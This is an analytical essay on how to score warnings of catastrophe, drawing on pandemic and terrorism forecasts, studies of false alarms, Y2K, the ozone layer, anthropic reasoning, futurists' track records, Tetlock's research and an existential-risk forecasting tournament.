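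The undated warnings were still worth acting on, because the precautions were cheap and useful whenever the pandemic came. In 2016 an international commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparedness. The IMF later put the economic losses from Covid-19 at nearly $14 trillion. If the annual risk of such a pandemic is 1 in 59, the spending would pay for itself by preventing 2% of such losses. If the risk is 1 in 130, it would have to prevent about 4%.

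Marani and colleagues' distribution further strengthens the case for precaution. Its tail exponent, α, is 0.71, and the formula gives an infinite average loss for any α below 1. The real average is finite because the population is finite, but it depends mostly on epidemics worse than any in the record.

### Nuclear and biological terrorism

Experts on terrorism have put deadlines on their warnings, which most pandemic experts avoided doing. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the following decade was more likely than not "on the current path". In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 security experts, who estimated the chance of various attacks somewhere in the world within five and ten years. *World at Risk*, the December 2008 report of a commission set up by Congress that included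 Allison, warned that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively.

The scores in the table assume that none of the attacks happened. "More likely than not" counts as 51%, the most lenient interpretation, and the figures from the Lugar survey are average answers.

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Probability | Brier score | Log score |
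|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allison | Nuclear attack on the US | 2014 | 51% | 0.26 | −0.71 |
| Lugar survey | Nuclear attack anywhere | 2010 | 16% | 0.03 | −0.18 |
| Lugar survey | Nuclear attack anywhere | 2015 | 29% | 0.09 | −0.35 |
| Lugar survey | Major biological attack | 2015 | 33% | 0.11 | −0.39 |
| Lugar survey | Major radiological attack | 2015 | 40% | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| 2008 commission | Terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction | End of 2013 | 51% | 0.26 | −0.71 |

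A forecaster who gave each of these risks a 5% probability would have a Brier score of 0.0025 and a log score of −0.05. But a single decade without an attack is only about twice as likely under a 5% forecast as under Allison's. The commission's failed forecast adds less evidence than a second independent case would, because it covered much of the same period and partly the same threat.

Allison's estimate was also high compared with those of other experts. He gave a nuclear attack on the United States alone a better than even chance in ten years, while the experts in the Lugar survey, a year later, gave an attack anywhere in the world a 29% chance on average. His forecast implies a risk of nearly 7% a year. If the risk had been that high every year since 1945, the chance of 59 years without such an attack would have been under 2%. Allison had reasons to think the danger had grown, including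 poorly guarded material in the former Soviet Union and al-Qaeda's interest in a bomb. These reasons support a forecast above the historical rate but don't establish how far above it.

The scores for biological and chemical weapons depend on what counts as an attack. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi mailed letters containing ricin, a biological toxin, to President Obama and a senator. Nobody was hurt. If those letters count, the commission's forecast came true eight months before its deadline, and its Brier score improves slightly to 0.24. But the commission was clearly worried about mass deaths, so counting the letters would be unfair to everyone who had disagreed with its forecast.

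The experts in the Lugar survey also gave a major chemical attack a 31% chance within ten years. In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States and many other governments blamed the Syrian government. If attacks by governments count, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.48 and a log score of −1.17. If they don't, the scores are 0.10 and −0.37.

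Those who gave the warnings can reply that their precautions worked. Both Allison and the commission had made their forecasts conditional on the world not acting. After 2004, governments removed weapons-grade uranium from many countries, improved security at nuclear sites and weakened al-Qaeda. Allison discussed whether the precautions worked in a 2018 article, *Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?*

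This reply is fair in principle, but it does not make the failed forecast a success. Suppose the risk really was 51% in 2004 and the precautions halved it. A decade without an attack would then have been about 75% likely, whereas a sceptic who put the risk at 5% all along would have given it a 95% chance. The outcome would still slightly favour the sceptic. If the precautions had removed nearly all of the risk, the outcome would favour neither side, and in neither case would it be evidence that the original 51% was right.

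The reply also needs evidence that the condition changed. The commission had considered a biological attack more likely than a nuclear one. In its January 2010 report card on the US government's progress, the commission gave an F for the country's ability to respond quickly to a biological attack and prevent mass casualties. By the commission's own account, then, the world had not acted decisively on the danger the commission considered greatest, at least in the first year of its five-year forecast.

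For nuclear terrorism, precursors are a better test. Terrorists would need to obtain highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and police have occasionally seized stolen samples. The largest known seizures date from the early and mid-1990s, and later ones mostly involved much smaller amounts. This suggests that security had improved before Allison published his forecast, probably in part because of the programme that Lugar and Senator Sam Nunn had started in 1991 to secure Soviet weapons. The decline is some evidence that precautions reduced the risk, but also that the risk in 2004 was lower than Allison thought. Seizures are an imperfect guide, since nobody knows how many thefts went undetected.

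## Collections of past warnings and what they leave out

Case histories picked one at a time can make the people who warned look wise or foolish, so some authors have gathered larger sets. One collection starts from alleged false alarms to check how many were really false. In another, the starting points are disasters, and the search is for an expert whom officials ignored. In both, the authors conclude that governments should listen to warnings more, but because of how they chose their cases, neither collection can show how often warnings come true.

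### Four false alarms out of 88

Critics of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) found 88 alleged examples by searching the literature and interviewing experts. Hansen and Tickner presented the results again for the European Environment Agency in 2013. They judged each case from reviews by international bodies or, where there were none, from national agencies or journal articles.

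| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The false alarms were saccharin, the 1976 swine flu programme, US restrictions on irradiating food, and the US response to southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture expected the blight to ruin much of the harvest, so it decided that farmers should plant more corn. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. The United States required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later found that the mechanism does not seem to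 apply to humans. Hansen and Tickner defend the corn and saccharin decisions as reasonable at the time, so these two false alarms are not clear examples of bad judgement.

The count is low partly because the definition is narrow. A case is a false alarm only if a government regulated the activity and there is now at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was wrong and led many British parents to stop vaccinating their children, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine.

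That definition suits a study of regulators, but someone scoring the people who warn should count a false alarm whether or not a government acted on it. Under this looser rule, the 11 unregulated cases become candidates, and the number of false alarms rises from 4 to at most 15, or 17% of the total. As a share of real risks and false alarms combined, false alarms rise from 4 in 32 (13%) to as many as 15 in 43 (35%). The true figure is lower because some of the 11 were real dangers, including the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device whose manufacturer went bankrupt over injury claims.

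The 32 undecided cases could change the count even more. If half of those dangers turn out not to exist, the looser count rises to 31, or 35% of all 88 cases.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that the study classifies many uncertain risks as real when nobody has shown any harm. He says it treats deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as proven causes. It also counts a risk as real because a company had contaminated its own product. Some entries in the full list support his complaint. For example, the flavouring monosodium glutamate appears as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration classes it as generally recognised as safe.

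Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they are confident that genuine false alarms are few. They also say that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that governments ignored. The 88 cases can't establish the second claim, because they are accusations of overreaction, most of them from four publications. Such a list should contain an unusually large share of false alarms, which makes the low count more striking. But it leaves out every warning that nobody complained about, including those that people forgot. The list is good evidence that critics of regulation often call a danger imaginary too soon, but it doesn't show how often warnings in general are false.

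### Starting from disasters

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who had both worked for the US National Security Council, describe experts whom officials ignored before Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, Fukushima and other disasters. Their expert on Fukushima is Okamura, the geologist who brought up the tsunami of 869. Their expert on the banking crisis is Whitney, who was right about Citigroup and then badly wrong about municipal bonds.

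Clarke and Eddy derive 24 factors from these stories and call them the Cassandra coefficient, after the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, lists some of them: nothing like the predicted event has happened before, no official is clearly responsible for it, the decision-makers lack the expertise to follow the argument, or the person warning has an off-putting personality. Clarke and Eddy offer no formula for weighing the factors and leave that to an analyst's judgement.

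A factor helps to identify true warnings only if it is more common among them than among false ones. Suppose six of seven experts who were right had an off-putting personality. If six in seven experts who were wrong had one too, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the factor is useless. If only three in seven did, the ratio is 2, and a warning with a 5% chance of being right rises to about 10%. Clarke and Eddy did not score a matched set of failed warnings, so nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth.

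With so many factors and so few disasters, some patterns will also appear by luck. If every factor were present in half of all warnings, true or false, the chance of finding a given factor in at least six of seven cases would be about 6%. Among 24 independent factors, one or two should pass that test even if none helps tell true warnings from false ones.

Several of the factors explain why officials fail to act but don't indicate whether the danger is real. A crowded agenda delays the response to true and false warnings alike. The lack of precedent is, if anything, a reason to start from a low base rate.

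An investor's blog post, *Book review*, applied Clarke and Eddy's factors to Bernard Madoff's fraud, one of the cases in their book. Ten factors supported taking the warnings seriously, eight clearly did not, and six were unclear. The reviewer concluded that the method would have given the warnings about Madoff somewhat low priority. He also says that thousands of people as competent as the one who was right about Citigroup warn about problems at particular companies, and that he ignores most of them because their good and bad warnings look so alike. This is one person's scoring, and Clarke and Eddy might score the case differently, but a method that leaves so much room for disagreement is hard to test.

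The second half of the book presents seven current warnings. More than nine years later, one has clearly come true.

| Warning | Since 2017 |
|---|---|
| Pandemic | Covid-19 began within three years |
| Rising seas | Seas have kept rising by about 4 mm a year, and the feared rise of several metres would take much longer |
| Nuclear winter | No nuclear war |
| Asteroid impact | No major impact, and NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit in a 2022 test |
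| Loss of control over AI | No catastrophe |
| Attacks through connected devices | Malware shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, but no such attack has caused mass deaths |
| Gene editing | A Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, but no catastrophe followed |

The pandemic counts as a hit, though many other people had given the same warning. At a base rate of 1% to 3% a year, the chance of a pandemic within three years was 3% to 9%. The other six cases are still open. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, still lists climate change, nuclear weapons, AI and engineered biology among the threats to humanity. One hit and six open cases provide almost no evidence about whether the 24 factors work.

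### How to draw a fair sample

A researcher who wants to know how often warnings come true has to choose them without knowing what happened next. One way is to pick random dates in an archive, such as a newspaper or the records of a parliament, and collect every statement from those dates that meets a written definition of a warning. The dates should be long enough ago for most of the warnings' deadlines to have passed. This method includes forgotten warnings, which are probably the majority.

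Next, coders who do not know the outcomes record the five parts of a scorable warning, or note which are missing. If a warning has no deadline, the researchers should choose several in advance, such as five, ten and twenty years, and report the results for each. Removing names and dates helps to hide the outcomes from the coders, but they will still recognise some warnings, such as one about O-rings on the Space Shuttle. They can mark the cases they recognise so that the researchers can check whether excluding them changes the result.

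A separate team should decide whether each predicted event happened, without reading the arguments that it would. To find disasters that nobody warned about, the researchers also need an independently compiled list of disasters from the same period to check against the archive. They should count repeats of one scientist's warning as one case.

Such a sample has to be large. If one warning in twenty came true, 200 warnings would include about ten hits, and the 95% interval for the hit rate would still run from about 2% to 9%. Ten hits are also too few to test many factors. Researchers could test Clarke and Eddy's list with less work by taking every hit they can find and matching each with several failed warnings from the same field and year. Whitney's warning, for example, might be matched with other bank analysts' pessimistic notes from late 2007. Researchers can use a matched set to estimate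 likelihood ratios for the factors, but not the hit rate, because they decide how many failures to include.

The nearest thing to a fair sample is a set of 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971, including ones about fluoridation, the pesticide DDT and birth control pills. Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, took them from a list of public controversies that Edward Lawless published in 1977, before scientists had settled many of the questions. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's 2004 book, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. That makes the false share 42%, with a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 60%. This is a much better estimate than one based on alleged overreactions. However, Lawless's list leaves out warnings that never became controversial, and most of the hazards were far smaller than a pandemic or a reactor accident.

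Mazur also looked for early signs that distinguish valid warnings. Warnings were more likely to be valid if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, rather than from a government agent or a citizens' group, and if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health scares. Heavy publicity made no difference. Rachel Carson's warning about DDT, which Resources calls arguably the most important case for the environmental movement, lacked both signs of a valid warning. Mazur found these patterns with decades of hindsight and in only 31 cases, so they need testing on a fresh set.

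Even careful judges can disagree about how a warning turned out. In 1959 US officials warned that some cranberries contained a weedkiller that might cause cancer. Resources describes this as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner list it as undecided. A fair sample would need to have more than one person judge each outcome and to report how often they disagreed.

### Warnings that people acted on

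Even with a fair sample, a scorer would misjudge some warnings that prompted people to prevent the disaster. The millennium bug is the standard example. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, and programmers warned that these programs would mistake 2000 for 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, about $100 billion of it in the United States. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and Clarke and Eddy's book counts the warnings about the bug as failed.

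Italy, Russia and South Korea started late on Year 2000 computer repairs and spent far less than the United States, yet they had no serious breakdowns either. This is partial evidence that much of the American spending bought little extra safety.

The comparison is less useful for judging what would have happened if nobody had acted. Late starters used many of the same programs as everyone else, which suppliers had already repaired. They could also learn from other countries which systems needed attention, and some relied less on computers. If suppliers' repairs had removed 90% of a country's risk before its own government did anything, a New Year with few failures there would be weak evidence of how large the original danger was.

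Some unrepaired programs did fail. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date change, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. The best evidence about the original danger would come from tests before 2000 in which engineers set the clocks forward on unrepaired systems. A scorer could use the records to see how often essential systems stopped and how often they only printed a wrong date. The predictions of general collapse look exaggerated on the evidence from the late starters, but the narrower warning that many programs would go wrong without repair was correct.

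The ozone warning can't be tested by comparing countries that acted with countries that didn't, because the whole world shares one atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut production under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The case is among the 88 because some critics later called the danger a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk.

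In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, assuming that production of ozone-depleting gases would have kept growing by 3% a year. In their model, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The result depends on the growth rate, and some cuts would have happened without the treaty, since the United States had already banned most sprays containing these gases in 1978.

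This is still much stronger evidence than a general claim that precautions must have worked. The chemistry is well understood, and modellers can check whether the same model reproduces the ozone losses that did occur, including the hole over Antarctica reported in 1985. But nobody had predicted such a severe loss over one region, and in 1984 the US National Research Council had expected an eventual global loss of only 2% to 4%. A scorer should credit Molina and Rowland with the mechanism, but should not credit them or their colleagues with an accurate forecast of where and how fast the damage would come.

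A warning can still be shown to be right after people act on it. *Book review* mentions another nuclear plant in Japan that was adequately protected from the 2011 tsunami because its owners had believed someone who warned them. The tsunami still came, which showed that this person had been right. Warnings about dangers that people create are the hardest to check, because the precaution stops the hazard itself.

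### When nobody is left to keep score

If a warning of human extinction came true, no one would be left to record it. Every extinction warning whose deadline has passed is therefore a false alarm, however well the people who gave it judged the risk. The essay *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* concludes that a long list of failed doomsday predictions is little reason to dismiss the next one.

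The essay relies on *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which argues that people who estimate the risk of asteroid impacts or giant volcanic eruptions from the historical record will systematically underestimate it, because the worst events would have left no observers. An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), applies similar reasoning to the asteroid that struck about 65 million years ago, arguing that humans would not have evolved if it had been much smaller or much larger.

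Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a 50% chance of a giant eruption in a given period. An eruption leaves survivors only 10% of the time. About 500 planets have an eruption, and life survives on 50 of them. Life also continues on the 500 planets without one. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, only 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true risk is 5.5 times that figure. In general, if *P* is the chance of an eruption and *Q* the chance of surviving one, the ratio is

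(1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*,

which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues say, we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion about estimates does not follow. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, points out that survival is evidence of low risk. Suppose observers look back over 11 periods, find exactly one eruption, and want to know whether the true risk per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

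| | If the risk is 1 in 2 | If the risk is 1 in 11 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for the lower risk |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% | 3.9 to 1 for the higher risk |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for the lower risk |

The shadow argument uses only the middle row. Taken together, the evidence strongly favours a risk of 1 in 11, which is the rate the observers would have got by simply counting eruptions. This is no coincidence. The probability of a history with *k* eruptions in *n* periods, all of them survived, is proportional to

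*P*^*k* (1 − *P*)^(*n* − *k*) × *Q*^*k*.

The factor *Q*^*k* does not depend on *P*, so once people know how many eruptions there were, their survival gives them no further information about how often eruptions happen.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow can answer that nobody could ever observe their own extinction, so people should not treat their survival as evidence. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford tests this idea with Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pulls the trigger, and survives. If survival were not evidence of which gun the player had picked, the player would have no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000. One commenter objected that the calculation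 should take survival as given, but later withdrew the argument.

Thomas makes the same point with an observer on Mars, who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She can count Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth knows the same history and differs only in knowing that they are the observer on Earth, which has no bearing on how common fatal eruptions are.

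Philosophers still disagree about whether people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from some group of observers, and if so, which group. Crisford finds that the anthropic shadow reappears if there are many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of their planet's history. He considers that choice of group arbitrary, and it is hard to see why an estimate of volcanic risk should depend on it.

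The answer affects estimates of natural extinction risk. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bases its estimate on the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed. If the annual risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million. The paper treats the anthropic shadow as a possible bias, because a species may take a long time to become able to study its own past. In the extreme case where that takes 200,000 years, correcting for the bias makes the whole record uninformative. Thomas replies that people learned how long this development took from fossils and other evidence, and that humans still had to avoid extinction for those 200,000 years.

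*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) considers events that would destroy the Earth or even the observable universe, and tries to avoid the bias by using the date when the Earth formed. If such events were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. This gives an average interval of at least 2.5 billion years between catastrophes. Thomas calculates that the record of survival alone supports a longer minimum of about 4.5 billion years.

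Survival is much weaker evidence about dangers that people have created recently. Humans have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. If the annual risk of extinction from them were 1%, the chance of surviving this long would be 44%, and if it were 0.1%, the chance would be 92%. The record favours the lower figure by only about two to one. The short period, rather than the anthropic shadow, is why failed predictions of nuclear extinction are weak evidence that the risk is negligible.

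A track record of extinction warnings can't be fair to the people who gave them, because it can only be scored if humanity survives. Suppose the true risk in some period is 10%, and one forecaster says 10% while another says zero. Whenever anyone is left to compare them, the forecaster who said zero gets the better score. Forecasts of smaller disasters are a fairer test, because people will be there to check them whether or not the disasters happen. Someone who expects a pandemic to end humanity should usually also expect more pandemics that kill millions.

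## Grading forecasters on predictions that have already resolved

People who warn of distant disasters often also make shorter-term predictions about wars, elections or new technology, and many of these have already resolved. A scorer can check what someone has published, or ask them new questions under agreed rules and wait a few years for the outcomes. Either method gives the scorer far more outcomes to check than waiting for the disaster would. It is less clear whether scoring well on these predictions is a reason to trust someone's warning.

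### How to grade old predictions

The scorer first has to collect everything a person predicted, because people mostly remember the predictions that came true. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research tried this with three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It searched 475 files of essays, books and interviews, which covered about a third of their non-fiction. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the work, writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose them because they were famous for their fiction, not for being right.

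The next step is to settle what each prediction claims, and by when, before checking what happened. Luke Muehlhauser, who surveyed old long-range forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2019, found that they are often too imprecise to judge. Even a precise forecast may depend on a statistic that nobody reliably collects any more. Most of the science fiction writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave each one the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. A guessed deadline can easily change whether a prediction counts as correct.

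Difficulty also matters, since anyone can build a good record by predicting the obvious. Arb rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no trend to go on.

Finally, several people should grade each prediction independently. According to Open Philanthropy, Richard Albright had eight experts do this for 100 technology forecasts from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. The experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate.

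Graders often disagree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same grade as Arb. Spicer had adjusted the model's instructions to bring its grades closer to Arb's, so two independent graders might agree less often.

### Why two graders reached opposite verdicts

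The table shows how Arb graded predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Difficult predictions are those rated 4 or 5, excluding any with ambiguous results.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, without ambiguous cases | Share right, if ambiguous cases count as wrong | Difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
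| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Karnofsky considers Heinlein's record bad, Clarke's fairly solid and Asimov's impressive. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on the screens of their phones, but he also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky concludes that the three did about as well overall as one would expect of thoughtful people who weren't trying very hard.

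The programmer Dan Luu was much harsher in 2022. He graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time (4 of 59 predictions), Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Kurzweil's admirers often repeat his claim to be right 86% of the time. Most of the others on the list had made predictions that were too vague to score or too far in the future.

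Luu objects that Karnofsky excludes near misses instead of counting them as wrong. That exclusion explains only a small part of the gap, because the three writers were right 28% to 40% of the time even if every ambiguous case counts as wrong.

What counts as a prediction probably matters more. Luu excludes statements that something "may well" happen and predictions that an existing trend will continue, and he reads the rest literally. Arb counted a question about how computers might affect professional sport as a correct prediction. Reading literally can also change a score considerably. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, published nine predictions in 2004, and Luu gives him 4.5 out of 9 for what he wrote, but 7 or 8 if being roughly right is enough.

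Karnofsky and Luu also judged different people, with Kurzweil as the main overlap. Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to rate Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and later those for 2019, on a five-point scale from true to false. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong calls him an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. Karnofsky describes the record as between "mediocre" and "fine", although volunteers rated the 2019 predictions false or weakly false almost three times as often as true or weakly true.

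Luu replies that the volunteers chose which predictions to rate, so adding up their votes doesn't show what share of the predictions came true. A prediction rated by twenty people would count twenty times. When he averages the ratings for each of the 105 predictions for 2019, only three round to "true". He is right about the votes, but his own test is strict, since a prediction passes only if nearly all its raters agree it was true.

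Karnofsky and Luu also ask different questions. Karnofsky asks whether long-range prediction is hopeless, and a few detailed, surprising successes are enough to show that it isn't. Luu wants to know whose statements a reader could have relied on, which is closer to what someone deciding whether to act on a warning needs to know, so the strict reading is the better default. The scorer should still record timing errors separately, since some do little harm, as with Roubini's recession forecast.

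Neither set of percentages measures skill by itself. Muehlhauser interprets Kahn and Wiener as 90% to 95% confident in their forecasts, so being right 45% of the time makes them badly overconfident. But if only 5% of comparable developments happened, they were very good at picking which ones would happen. Nobody knows the base rate for such a mixed collection, and the difficulty ratings are a weak substitute because the raters knew what had happened. Clarke predicted in 1964 that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth. Arb first rated this prediction as difficult but later lowered the rating to 3, and Karnofsky disagreed.

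A perfect record can also come from avoiding hard questions. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his resolved public bets, largely by betting against people who expected dramatic change. His record is a good reason to take his side of a bet, but someone with this strategy will rarely warn of anything.

One of the failed predictions that Luu discusses was a warning of catastrophe. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He gave a size and a deadline, and he ruled out the defence that people had acted in time. Famine on that scale did not come, and a later edition changed the date to "1970s and 1980s". Luu also looked informally at well-known pessimists, without counting their predictions, and his impression is that they have been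 no more accurate than the optimists.

### Asking experts for probabilities

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking people for probabilities before the events. His study began in the 1980s and ran for almost twenty years. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as economic growth and the risk of war. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the number above 82,000, probably because it counts each probability separately.

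In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins explains how Tetlock graded experts' forecasts. Each question had three possible answers, such as whether a government would lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election. The expert divided ten points among the answers. Tetlock then measured calibration and discrimination, and compared the experts with someone who gave every answer a one-in-three chance.

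The experts barely beat that baseline. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse, which popular accounts rarely mention. Simply predicting that the recent past would continue worked better than the experts' forecasts, and statistical models did better still. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events the experts considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

Forecasters' years of experience had little effect on their accuracy, but their style of thinking mattered. Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for people who explain everything with one big idea and "foxes" for those who combine many partial explanations. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. When an outcome surprised them, they changed their minds by about 59% of the amount their own earlier probabilities implied, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Tetlock says journalists prefer hedgehogs because confident people with a clear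 story make better television.

Some experts defended their failed predictions by saying they had made the right mistake, since it is better to be safe than sorry. People whose warnings don't come true often say the same. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this defense, but the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes.

Many warnings rely on detailed scenarios, and another of Tetlock's experiments tested how experts judge them. He asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, then divided the possibilities into many specific scenarios and asked for the probability of each. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.58, and 2.09 among foxes. Someone who lists ten routes to a disaster and estimates each separately may therefore greatly overstate the total risk.

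The study may have made the experts look somewhat worse than they were, because they were anonymous, had no reward for accuracy and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads. Caplan adds that the three answers they could choose from were all plausible, so the experts got no credit for knowing which outcomes were absurd.

Tetlock also found that accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead, which is discouraging for judging long-range warnings. A later paper, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), is more encouraging about some slow-moving dangers. It returned to forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than well-informed generalists at telling which countries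 would go nuclear. The follow-up article *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* calls this the surprise finding. New nuclear powers are rare, so this is some of the most relevant evidence that expertise can help with rare, distant events, but it also means the result depends on a handful of countries.

From 2011, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament with more than 200 questions over its first two years. Tetlock's team won. Each year it named its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams together. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the next year, but they did not. This shows that some people are better at forecasting, at least up to about two years ahead. The next thing to test was whether they are also better at judging disasters decades away.

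### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Participants forecast the distant risks and many nearer events, and could earn money by persuading others. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Its announcement of the results, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, gives the median estimates.

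| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |

Few participants changed their minds. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, measured in percentage points. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that their estimates reflected their general outlook as well as their knowledge of each subject.

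The experts may not be typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that pays particular attention to extinction risks, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51%, compared with 19% of superforecasters).

Small probabilities are hard to measure. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the sixfold gap between the two groups. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's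 research director says nobody yet knows how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

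Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probabilities the groups gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
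| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but this assumes the results were independent, and all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models. Counting them as a single result lowers the ratio to about 3 to 1.

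The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. In these examples the experts always expected faster change, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore come partly from a general expectation of rapid change, and not only from their knowledge of AI.

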